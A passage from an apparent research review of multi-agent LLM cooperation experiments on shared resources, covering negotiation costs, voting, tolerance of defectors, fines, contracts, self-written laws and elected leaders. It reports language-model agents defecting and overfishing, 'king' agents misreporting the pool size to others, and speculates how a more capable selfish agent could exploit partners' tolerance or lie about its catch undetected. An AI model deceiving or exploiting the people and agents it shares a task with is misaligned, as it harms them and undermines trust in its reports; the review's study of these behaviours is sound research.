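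At this size, half the agents must take one ton each every month while the other half take nothing. This is a further difficulty for identical agents, because they have no reason to choose differently. In another of the researchers' games, two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight items, and whenever both reached for the same item, neither got it. When the model always gave its most probable answer and the two agents had identical descriptions, they succeeded in 0.7 percent of games. Naming them A0 and A1 raised the success rate to 92.7 percent.

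The same labels would let a hundred agents fish in alternate months. Each agent could also toss a coin to decide whether to fish, which would usually keep the total within 10 tons of the limit, but all of them would have to adopt that rule without discussing it. If the agents could still hold a conversation, one message could be enough for them to agree on either rule.

### The cost of talking

If each of N agents negotiates separately with every other, there are N(N − 1)/2 conversations. A group chat needs only one message per agent in each round of discussion, but every agent has to read all the others' messages.

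| Agents | Pairs | Messages in one round of chat | Times an agent reads a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 380 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 9,900 |

Twenty times as many agents thus have almost 500 times as much to read in total. Replying to a proposal takes another round, and agents that disagree may need several. Piatti and colleagues said this growing burden makes it difficult to extend GovSim to larger populations, because each agent has to take account of what all the others do and say.

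*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the conversation with a vote. In each round, every agent proposes a short rule for the group, such as a limit on fishing. The agents then vote on the distinct proposals, and the software announces the winner to everyone. This takes two model calls per agent regardless of group size, so a hundred agents need 200 calls a round.

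The ballot can still grow long if a hundred agents make a hundred different proposals. Each agent must then read as much as in one round of chat, although only once. If the proposals are numbers, agents don't have to read them, because the software can adopt the median, as Gupta and colleagues did in simulations with simple rule-based agents. The median also limits what an agent can gain by exaggerating. If the median is 10 tons, an agent that proposes 50 has no more influence on it than one that proposes 11.

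Their language-model agents had a harder task than GovSim's. Nobody told them how their fishing affected their payoffs, and a half-full lake regrew by only 10 or 30 percent a round, compared with 100 percent in GovSim. They could punish each other at a cost, and they could see how well others were doing and imitate the successful ones. A run ended when the lake collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

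GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B were tested without the vote, the imitation or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, groups with only imitation 17.6, and groups with only the vote 27.1. Voting alone sometimes did better than voting and imitation together, especially when the agents started with selfish instructions. In those groups, imitation can spread the habits of whichever agent has recently caught the most.

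The benefit of voting depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about as long as the average group with neither mechanism. Groups of the other two models lasted 32.3 rounds. A vote gives everyone the same rule, but the agents still have to propose a good one. GPT-4o's proposals were cautious and hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, adjusted its targets early and raised them carefully later. Better planning and collective decisions therefore seem to reinforce each other, at least in small groups.

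Gupta and colleagues report results only for groups of ten agents, so their case for voting in large populations rests on how few resources voting requires. Voting also doesn't change the agents' incentives. The agents judge for themselves whether somebody has broken the rule, and an agent in a large group can vote for a low limit, hope that the others respect it, and take more than the limit.

### Good terms and bad terms

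How well agents negotiate may also depend on their relations with each other. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, told GovSim agents which of them were on good or bad terms. Depending on the condition, these relations described how favourably agents regarded each other, how much they trusted each other's statements, or how readily they followed each other's proposals. All the agents still shared one chat, so the relations did not affect who could talk to whom.

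In groups of three, agents told they had good relations did clearly better than agents told they had bad ones in 10 of 12 comparisons across four models. But compared with saying nothing about relations, describing them as good helped some models and harmed others. In groups of five, the description of relations hardly affected GPT-4.1. Telling agents they were neutral towards each other usually led to worse results than not mentioning relations.

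The pattern of relations mattered too, at least for one model. In groups of five Llama-3.3-70B agents, the researchers described four of the ten pairs as readily following each other's proposals. When these pairs formed a chain, the group's score, which mostly reflects survival and restraint, rose by 41 points over the version without stated relations. It rose by 27 points when they formed a star, with one agent linked to the other four, and by 0.3 points when they formed a branching tree. Each arrangement had only five runs, so the ranking could easily change with more. These agents could also all read everything, so the results don't establish that a large population should negotiate through chains of neighbours.

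Shen and colleagues had three different models debate exam questions and found a risk in friendly relations between agents. In one team, agents that readily followed each other resolved 77 percent of their initial disagreements, compared with 34 percent for agents that resisted each other. But only 58 percent of the agreements they reached were correct, compared with 67 percent for the resistant agents. Agents that share a lake could likewise agree too easily on the wrong limit. If all five accept a limit of 12 tons each and never revisit it, they can all keep to the agreement and still empty the lake in three months.

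### Broken promises and persuasion

Stronger models might use talk to restrain others or to deceive them, but these experiments provide little evidence of either. GovSim's measures record what each agent catches but not whether it had promised to catch less, so an agent that breaks its promise every month can score the same as one that never makes a promise. The overfishing agents that avoided the subject in the chat did not persuade others to give them a larger share, but they ran on models from 2024, which Piatti and colleagues thought were too limited to negotiate successfully.

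The clearest example of persuasion comes from the same study. After four GPT-4o agents had shared the resource for three months, a fifth agent joined them, told to care only about its own profit. In one run, it caught a large amount in its first month, then cut back after the others explained their limit and urged it to comply. In other runs, the resource collapsed. The newcomer also ran on GPT-4o, so the example does not show whether a stronger model could restrain a weaker one or would itself be harder to restrain.

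Researchers could directly test whether agents keep their promises by comparing the catch an agent announces in the chat with what it takes the following month. Repeating this with successive models and larger groups would show whether better reasoners keep their word less often. The tests should include groups of more than eleven agents, where a selfish agent has a reason to empty the lake in a year-long game even if it trusts the others.

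## How many defectors a cooperating group can absorb

An agreement to fish sustainably can survive a few agents that ignore it. If one agent takes too much, the others can keep the fish population from collapsing by taking less. The number of defectors a group can absorb depends on how much each defector can take and how much the others are willing to give up.

### What the others can make up for

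Suppose GovSim's lake is full, so five agents can sustainably take 50 tons a month together, but some of them always take 20 tons each. The table shows what remains for each of the others, and what one of them could catch by emptying the lake instead.

| Agents taking 20 tons | Left for each of the others per month (tons) | Their catch over twelve months (tons) | Catch from emptying the lake (tons) |
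|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 90 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 40 | 53.3 |
| 3 | nothing | – | – |

Three such agents together catch more than the sustainability threshold, so the lake is empty in the third month even if the other two stop fishing.

Five agents can therefore absorb two defectors, but selfish agents would tolerate only one. A selfish agent that expects to fish for a year, with a share of x tons a month, gains from holding back only if 12x ≥ 50 + x, so its share must be at least about 4.5 tons. Each of the others still gets 7.5 tons a month with one defector, but only 3.3 tons with two, and would then do better to take everything at once.

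When the other agents make up for a defector, they also reward it. The defector that takes 20 tons a month catches 240 tons in a year, while the four agents that saved the lake catch 90 each. If users copy the set-ups that earn the most, as they do in the simulations by Willis and colleagues, there will soon be more defectors.

If the lake stays at 100 tons, it can never support more than two of these defectors. That is 40 percent of a group of five but only 2 percent of a group of a hundred. The result is different if the lake grows with the group and no agent can take more than c times its fair share. In a group of N agents, k defectors then use up at most k × c of the N sustainable shares, so the group can absorb them as long as

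k/N ≤ 1/c.

If each boat can hold at most twice the fair share, a group of any size can absorb defection by half its members, but only if the other half stop fishing. Without a limit on what a boat can hold, one agent can empty a lake of any size.

### The chance that somebody defects

Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of defecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N agents defects is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 5 percent for 5 agents, 63 percent for 100 and over 99.9 percent for 1,000. If one defector is enough to ruin the resource, a large group will almost certainly lose it.

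If individual harvests are capped, a larger group can be safer, because its proportion of defectors is usually closer to the average. Suppose each agent has a 30 percent chance of defecting and the group can absorb defection by half its members. A group of five would exceed that limit 16 percent of the time, and a group of a hundred less than 0.01 percent of the time.

Both calculations assume that agents defect independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Whatever makes one copy defect, such as a misleading sentence in its instructions, may make all of them defect. The table compares independent agents with two kinds of copies, keeping each agent's overall chance of defecting at about 1 percent. In the middle column, there is a 0.9 percent chance that something makes every copy defect. Otherwise, each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of defecting independently.

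| Agents | Independent | Mostly shared causes | Only shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 64% | 1% |

If one defector is enough to ruin the resource, a population of copies is safer than a population of independent agents, because even small independent risks add up, as with the 64 percent for a thousand agents. If a cap lets the group absorb many defectors, copies are more dangerous. A hundred independent agents, each with a 1 percent risk of defecting, would almost never produce fifty defectors, whereas a hundred copies that always act alike would all defect 1 percent of the time.

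The five GPT-4o-mini agents that Curvo and colleagues tested behaved almost identically, always taking the same amount. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues against treating cooperation as a stable property of a model, because models respond to how a game is worded. A developer could therefore change the behaviour of every copy of a model on the same day by rewriting its standard instructions.

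Copies of the same model can still behave differently, because they receive different conversations and their words are usually sampled partly at random. These experiments do not measure how often one copy defects while the others keep cooperating. Until someone measures this, a run in which five copies all cooperate should count as closer to one observation than to five.

### When the others stop cooperating

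A defector can deplete the resource by more than its own harvest if the others stop cooperating in response. According to *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), an earlier study found that language-model agents often defect permanently after a single betrayal in repeated games with two options. If agents in GovSim reacted this way, they would each start taking 20 tons after one of them did, and the lake would be empty the next month. The group then couldn't absorb a single defector, even if the lake could sustain one agent taking that much.

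In the experiments by Willis and colleagues, Claude's collective strategies were more forgiving and typically kept cooperating unless more than half of the others defected. A group of such agents can tolerate many defectors, but a selfish agent has little reason to fear that defecting will make the others stop cooperating.

### A selfish newcomer

Piatti and colleagues added a deliberate defector to groups of four GPT-4o agents in the fourth month. They instructed this selfish newcomer not to care whether any fish remained and to be willing to break rules. They also gave the original four an extra instruction to care about their village and its people, so this experiment differs from the standard game in two ways.

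Across the three settings, the survival rate fell from 53.3 percent (eight of fifteen runs) to 33.3 percent (five of fifteen), and equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7. All five surviving runs were in the fishery, where no group failed. No group preserved the pasture or the river, although GPT-4o had preserved the pasture once and the river twice without a newcomer. The pasture lasted 4.4 months on average and the river 3.4, so most of these runs ended at about the time the newcomer arrived.

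GPT-4o's caution may explain why the fishery survived. Four agents fishing at its usual rate of about 6 tons each take 24 tons from a full lake, which leaves 26 for a newcomer before the stock begins to shrink. The group's caution would normally waste fish, but here it left room for a defector. The average catch in the fishery was 81 tons per agent, more than the 71 tons that GPT-4o's agents caught in the standard game. (The paper's own comparison shows a decline from 108.8 tons, but that figure matches GPT-4-turbo's result in the standard game.)

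Discussion sometimes corrected the newcomer. In one conversation from Piatti and colleagues, the newcomer had caught 40 of the group's 80 tons that month. When another agent objected, the newcomer admitted trying to maximize "my immediate returns" and offered to discuss a more balanced plan. It may have been agreeable, as chat models tend to be, but a selfish planner could have agreed too, because with nine months left, an agent that took 10 tons a month from a full lake would catch 90 tons, compared with 60 if it emptied the lake at once.

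### Weaker models in the group

Curvo and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in the fishery. GPT-4o-mini usually takes 20 tons in the first month, while groups of only DeepSeek-V3 or only GPT-4-turbo had always preserved the lake. They ran each mixture three times.

| Group | Runs that survived | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 |
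| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 |

The DeepSeek groups roughly follow the arithmetic for agents that take 20 tons. They absorb one such agent easily, two with difficulty and three not at all. But the GPT-4o-mini agents overfished by mistake and were not persistent defectors. They reduced their catch once the others had explained the problem, and one said it had thought 20 tons would still leave enough fish. The group's survival depended on whether it could repair the damage.

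After one agent overfishes, the group must fish below its normal limit for the lake to recover. If one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each, the lake regrows to only 80 tons, and the group can then take no more than 40 without shrinking the stock further. Curvo and colleagues print a conversation in which the DeepSeek agents proposed 10 tons each because they thought this would leave 50 tons in the lake, when it would have left 30. The group then caught 46 tons, so the stock shrank again. These groups survived because the DeepSeek agents later cut their catches further when the lake was in danger.

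The GPT-4-turbo groups failed in all three runs, even though four agents could in principle make up for one defector. If a group catches 60 tons in the first month and 10 tons per agent in each later month, the lake starts the first four months at 100, 80, 60 and 20 tons and collapses in the fourth. That is close to the 3.7 months these groups lasted on average, though the published averages aren't enough to tell whether they failed for this reason.

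Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can guide weak ones towards sustainable fishing. The conversations support this, but only four of the fifteen mixed runs survived. With only three runs per mixture, the differences between neighbouring rows are uncertain. The results are better evidence that a group can correct an honest mistake than that it can withstand deliberate exploitation.

### One agent with the power to take the rest

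*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one of four agents more power than the others. The agents share a pool that starts at $120. What is left doubles after each round, up to $120, so they can sustainably take $60 a round, or $15 each. They play up to twelve rounds, know how many remain and cannot talk. Three of them choose first and may take up to $30 each. The fourth sees what they took before it chooses. As a "boss", it has the same $30 cap. As a "king", it can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

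The table shows survival rates for six of the eleven models, from five runs in each condition. All four agents in a group run on the same model.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
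| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5 percent lower with a boss than among equal agents, 72.7 percent lower with a king, and 87.3 percent lower with a king that could lie.

With the cap in place, GPT-5's groups absorbed a permanent defector for all twelve rounds. The bosses took about $30 every round, twice the fair share, and the workers took about $9 each. Agents can only take multiples of $3, so $9 was the most each worker could take without shrinking the pool. When Borah removed the cap, the groups lasted 3.8 rounds on average.

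Lying made less difference to how long the pool lasted. Across the six models in the table, kings misreported the pool's size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. The pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds when kings could lie, compared with 4.5 when they could not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, kings that could lie took a larger share of what remained.

Most of the early collapses look like mistakes by the king. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. If the other three take $15 each, a king that also takes $15 earns 15/3 + 60/4 = $20, and can earn the same again in the next round. A king that takes the remaining $75 earns $25 and ends the game, so it gains $5 but gives up $20 in every later round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, although the same model almost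 always chose correctly when Borah asked it to compare immediate extraction with a sustainable strategy.

GPT-4o's kings came closer to selfish planning. In the surviving runs, they took about $15 a round until the last round, when they took about $75 and explained that they no longer needed to preserve the pool. These runs count as complete successes in the survival rate.

These results don't show that stronger models handle power better or worse. GPT-5 did worse as a king than the older GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini did worse still. The agents also had no group chat in which to object.

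### A defector more capable than its partners

The deliberate defectors in these harvesting experiments were no more capable than their partners. GovSim's newcomer ran on the same model as the villagers, and Borah's kings on the same model as their subjects. In the mixed groups of Curvo and colleagues, the agents that overfished were the weaker ones. A selfish agent that reasons much better than the rest of its group could be harder to absorb.

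Such an agent could work out how much the others will tolerate. In the five-agent lake, selfish agents that expect to fish for a year will hold back as long as each of them gets at least 4.5 tons a month. A defector that knew this could take almost 32 tons a month, more than six times what each of the others gets, without giving them a reason to empty the lake. The lake would last all year, so the survival rate would be perfect. The other four could prevent this by threatening to empty the lake unless the defector took less, but carrying out the threat would end their own future catches, so a capable defector might correctly judge that they wouldn't do it.

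A defector could also avoid being noticed. Even when every catch is public, as in GovSim, it can agree to the group's limit and then take a ton or two more, perhaps without provoking a complaint. If agents reported their own catches, it could lie about them. A cap on each agent's harvest would not restrain a defector that could join under several names.

The closest evidence comes from Li and Shirado's public goods games with mixed groups of o1 and GPT-4o agents. The GPT-4o agents contributed less over time, which limited how much o1 could exploit them but also reduced the group's earnings. The agents couldn't communicate, so o1 couldn't persuade its partners to contribute more.

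Piatti and colleagues left tests with more advanced adversarial agents to future work, and Borah notes that his experiment did not cover larger groups or mixtures of models. Willis and colleagues tested large mixed groups, but the agents could not talk to each other. It is therefore unknown whether agents that share a lake and can talk to each other could restrain a selfish agent running on a much stronger model, or whether the stronger agent would persuade them to accept less.

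## Which rules and agreements keep agents cooperating

Agents that make up for an overfishing partner preserve the fish stock, but they let that partner earn more than they do. A group can prevent this by changing the payoffs so that an agent earns less from overfishing than from keeping to its share. Economists have studied several ways to do this, and researchers have now tried most of them on language models.

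### How each device changes the payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. Its simplest game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none.

*Repetition* lets a player respond to a defection by defecting from then on. In CoopEval, another round follows with probability 0.8, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that responds this way, a player that defects from the start expects 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 7, compared with 10 if it always cooperates.

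*Reputation* keeps agents cooperating when partners change every round. The victim of a defection cannot retaliate, but the defector's later partners can see its record and defect against it. They also have to recognise when an earlier defection was a fair response to a defector, or punishing defectors would ruin the punisher's own record.

A *mediator* is a program that uses a public rule to choose moves for any player that delegates to it. If both players delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects on that player's behalf, so a player that stays out can no longer exploit the other.

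A *contract* moves points between players depending on what they do. For example, a defector might have to give 2 points to a partner that cooperated. A *fine* also takes points from the defector, but only if somebody detects the defection.

The table shows what a player can expect if its partners cooperate, or delegate, and respond to defection as described.

| Device | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | What it requires |
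|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | – |
| Repetition | 10 | 7 | The same players will probably meet again |
| Reputation | 10 | 7 | Later partners see the record and act on it |
| Mediator | 2 | 1 | The mediator's rule is public and binding |
| Contract | 2 | 1 | Somebody enforces the payment |
| Fine of 4 points, half of defections detected | 2 | 1 | Somebody inspects and collects |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of their four devices. For the devices that rely on future rounds, the game must be likely enough to continue. But an equilibrium in which everyone defects remains possible. The devices give selfish agents a good reason to cooperate if they expect the others to cooperate, but the agents still have to come to expect this.

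### A fine for overfishing

In GovSim, a fisherman who takes 14 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each is still 2.4 tons ahead after bearing an equal share of the cut in the next month's catch. At the simulation's price of $1,000 a ton, that is worth $2,400.

If the group detects every violation, any fine above $2,400 makes this unprofitable. If it detects only one in four, the overfishing agent pays a quarter of the fine on average, so the fine has to exceed $9,600. For a group of N agents, overfishing does not pay if

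qF ≥ e(1 − 2/N),

where q is the probability of detection, F the fine and e the value of the extra catch. (An agent that dislikes risk would hold back at a somewhat smaller fine.)

The right-hand side rises only from $2,400 to almost $4,000 as the group grows, but the detection odds can change far more. In the next table, the lake grows with the group to keep each agent's share at 10 tons, and an inspector can check five agents a month.

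| Agents | Chance of detection | Smallest fine that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $2,400 |
| 50 | 10% | $38,400 |
| 500 | 1% | $398,400 |

An agent that keeps to its share earns $120,000 a year, so it could not pay the last of these fines, and the threat would not deter it. If the group can collect at most a year's income, it has to detect at least 3.3 percent of violations. A group of 500 would then have to inspect 17 agents a month instead of five.

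Confiscating only the extra catch is a weaker penalty. It deters overfishing when detection is certain, because the overfishing agent gains nothing and still bears part of the later cut. When detection is uncertain, it deters only if the chance of detection is at least 1 − 2/N in a group of N agents, which is 60 percent for five agents and 96 percent for fifty.

A fine can also come too late. If one agent empties the lake, the group may collect the fine but has no fish left. To prevent this, the group needs a cap that blocks any catch over the limit before it happens.

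### How well the devices work with language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, a game in which two sellers can each gain by undercutting the other, and one in which an investor entrusts money to a partner who may keep the returns. All agents were told to maximise their own points. In the tests of mediators and contracts, each agent proposed one and the group voted on which to use.

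On the scale below, universal defection scores 0 percent and universal cooperation scores 100 percent. The first three columns average over all combinations of models. The last column comes from a simulation where users keep switching to the models that earn the most.

| Device | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | All games, after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
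| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 17% | – |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners | 23% | 36% | 10% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best, especially among the newer models. With a mediator, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned over 85 percent of the gain from full cooperation, while GPT-4o earned 24 percent because it often failed to delegate to it. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a capable agent can help weaker ones by drafting a contract that they only have to accept. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for each player, whatever the others did.

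Adding a third player seems to have hurt every device except the contract. The figure for repetition fell from 77 percent in the prisoner's dilemma to 33 percent in the public goods game, even though a selfish player in either game should cooperate if another round is at least 50 percent likely. With three players, a single defector is enough to break up the cooperation of the other two, and a mixed group of three is more likely than a mixed pair to include one. The games also differ in wording and payoffs, so the comparison is only suggestive. The contract may have held up because it doesn't depend on how the other players will react in later rounds.

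When partners changed every round, cooperation dropped by almost half, and showing agents more of the history lowered it further. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so records of this kind gave them little reason to protect their reputation.

*CoopEval* did not replicate the earlier finding that stronger reasoners cooperate less. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, and even it free-rode in about 80 percent of its public goods decisions. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make comparing models with and without reasoning less informative than it used to be. The instructions also matter, because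 an agent told to maximise its own points in a single round is right to defect.

The last column contrasts with the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where copying successful users nearly eliminated cooperation in groups of 64. In *CoopEval*, copying raised cooperation to almost 100 percent, because under these devices the models that cooperated with each other also earned the most. No game in *CoopEval* has more than three players, but if the result held in larger groups, competition between users would protect a shared resource instead of ruining it.

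### Laws that agents write themselves

In those games, the researchers chose the mechanism and left the agents to fill in the details. Rehm gave his agents more freedom in GovSim-SelfGovern, the fishery in which each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round to survive. After the harvest, any agent can propose a law in the form of a short computer program. The software tests the law on a copy of the game, shows voters a summary of the law and its immediate effects, and enforces it in every later round if a majority approves. A law can cap catches, confiscate what an agent takes above its cap, redistribute savings or remove a member. The software records every catch, so agents can't overfish undetected and confiscation is enough to deter them.

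When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 groups with laws lasted twelve rounds without starvation, compared with 21 of 40 without laws. Each run with laws was paired with a run without them that used the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.035. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 0.211, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

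Laws made little difference under scarcity. When the lake shrank until it could barely feed five agents, 2 of 40 groups avoided starvation, with or without laws. When it shrank further, one group with laws avoided starvation, and no group without them did.

In this harshest version, the lake eventually yields 28 units a round while five agents need 35, so the group has to live off savings or lose a member. The agents drafted laws that removed members, but across all versions of the game, voters approved only 1.6 percent of those that would immediately remove a named agent, compared with 35.4 percent of those that capped catches. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the success rate from 2.5 to 15 percent, though the difference could be due to chance.

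Models voted for a removal law far more often when the ballot did not name the agent to be removed. Rehm had the models vote repeatedly on two versions of one removal law. When the removal would take effect at once and the ballot named the agent, 8.3 percent of votes were in favour. When it would take effect only in a later round, so the ballot named nobody, 54.7 percent were. Two-thirds of the voters on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most had not overlooked it. A group's ability to adopt a rule it needs may therefore depend on details of the voting software.

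In the harshest version, two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. One was extended reasoning, with which the agents passed 62 percent of proposed laws instead of 24 percent. The other was a common treasury of 100 units, enough to cover the shortfall of 7 units a round for fourteen rounds, though the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members, whereas every group that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed some.

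The table shows whether stronger models made better use of self-government. It lists, for each model, how many runs out of five lasted twelve rounds without starvation.

| Model | Plenty, no laws | Plenty, laws | Harshest, laws | Harshest, laws and reasoning | Harshest, laws and treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
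| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Sonnet did better than the smaller Haiku in every column, but in the other families the larger model was not consistently better. GPT-5.4 Nano gained as much from reasoning as GPT-5.4 Mini, and Mistral Large did worse than Mistral Small when fish were plentiful. Without laws, Mistral Large's agents never took more than the lake could replace, and the fish lasted all twelve rounds in every run, but some agents starved because they took too little. Mistral Large also had no extended reasoning mode. With five runs per cell, most differences between models could be due to chance. The clearest gain from capability comes from giving the same model time to reason, which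 helped five of the eight models.

### Elected leaders

A group can also elect a leader that has no power over anyone's catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to a version of GovSim in which the stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3 each month. Before every harvest, four candidates publish plans, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Each agent still decides privately how much to take. Only the leader sees what everyone caught, and it reports this to the group, truthfully or not.

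Elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6 percent and the group's welfare by 55.4 percent. This is a large effect, given that electing a leader doesn't change the payoffs from overfishing. A leader's plan may work like an unenforced promise that contains a number, by giving all agents the same limit to aim for. Agents may also hesitate to overfish when the leader can tell the others about it.

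But the groups with elections also had different members. Their candidates had instructions that ranged from altruistic to competitive, and every slate included at least one candidate instructed to care about the group's reward. Voters elected these candidates most often. Groups without leaders had only agents with neutral instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a few agents instructed to care about the group and giving one of them the most influence.

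### What rules cannot cover

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that no set of rules can fully replace agents that care about each other's welfare. A rule can depend only on what its enforcer can observe. Suppose the software at the lake weighs each catch but cannot tell young fish from old ones, and young fish are easier to catch. Neither a cap in tons nor any other rule about weight can then stop agents from knowingly taking the young fish on which next year's stock depends.

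To state this formally, they compare two quantities for each possible state of the world ω. W*(ω) is the highest total payoff that the group could reach, and W̄(M, ω) is the highest that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium under the rules M. The cooperation gap is the average difference between them:

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W̄(M, ω)].

Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is positive for every set of rules M. They assume that, whatever the rules, there is a nonzero probability of a state in which no outcome that is best for the group is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The proof is short because this condition already contains most of the conclusion. If selfish agents sometimes cannot reach the best outcome, their average result must fall short of it. The practical importance of the proof depends on how often the condition holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if a contract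 can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider such contracts unrealistic.

Their remedy is an agent that maximises

V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W the total payoff of the group, and λ the weight that it gives to that total. In the example of the fine, an agent that takes an extra ton gains 1 − 2/N tons after its share of the later cut, while the group as a whole loses one ton. The agent therefore holds back if λ ≥ 1 − 2/N, which is always less than 1. An agent that values the group's total as much as its own income would keep to its share in a group of any size, without inspectors.

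Huang and colleagues tested the argument on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one experiment, two players in a prisoner's dilemma chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. A contract could not depend on effort. The table shows how close the players came to the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
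|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 0.0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

With an enforced contract, selfish agents mostly cooperated but made little effort. When the researchers removed the choice of effort, so that the contract could cover everything, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents fell from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

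The top and bottom rows partly measure obedience, since the prosocial agents had instructions to pursue the total that the score reflects. The middle row is more informative because its agents had neither instruction. They rarely reached the best outcome without an agreement, but usually did after making one, even though nobody enforced it. For models as developers release them, an opportunity to agree may matter more than enforcement, at least when no user tells them to be selfish.

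*CoopEval* seems to contradict the claim that rules are not enough, because its selfish agents achieved 80 percent of the possible gain with contracts, and nearly all of it after users switched to the models that earned the most. But players in its games choose from only two to four actions, and a contract can attach a payment to each one. The gap between selfish and prosocial agents also shrank under these conditions in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that enforceable rules can be enough when they cover every action that matters, and that selfish agents exploit whatever the rules leave out. *CoopEval* is the better guide for cases such as a lake where only the weight of the catch matters, or a service that counts requests.

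Even when contracts are enforceable, agents have to write good rules. In a fishery that Huang and colleagues adapted from GovSim, agents that negotiated enforceable contracts often capped their catch far below what the lake could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12.2 percent of the rounds in which a contract was wasteful. When regrowth was predictable, enforced contracts extended survival from 6.2 to 8.3 months in selfish groups, but lowered the total catch across all groups. Replacing selfish agents with prosocial ones lengthened survival by 4.2 months on average.

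A single selfish agent can still cause a collapse in a group of prosocial agents. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before they work together, to verify that the others are prosocial. Until such checks exist, a group that relies on its members being prosocial also needs a cap or a fine for those that are not. Most of the models tested were not prosocial by default. In the simplest games, without a contract or special instructions, four of the five behaved as if λ were close to zero. GPT-4o was the exception, as it was in *CoopEval*.

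### What hundreds of agents could afford

Rehm's groups had five members each, and nobody has tried these rules and agreements on a shared resource with hundreds of agents that can be identified and sanctioned. We can still use counting to estimate how much monitoring each would take.

| Device | What somebody has to do each month | With 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment by peers | Every agent checks every other | 249,500 checks |
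| Separate contracts between all pairs | Enforce each contract | 124,750 contracts |
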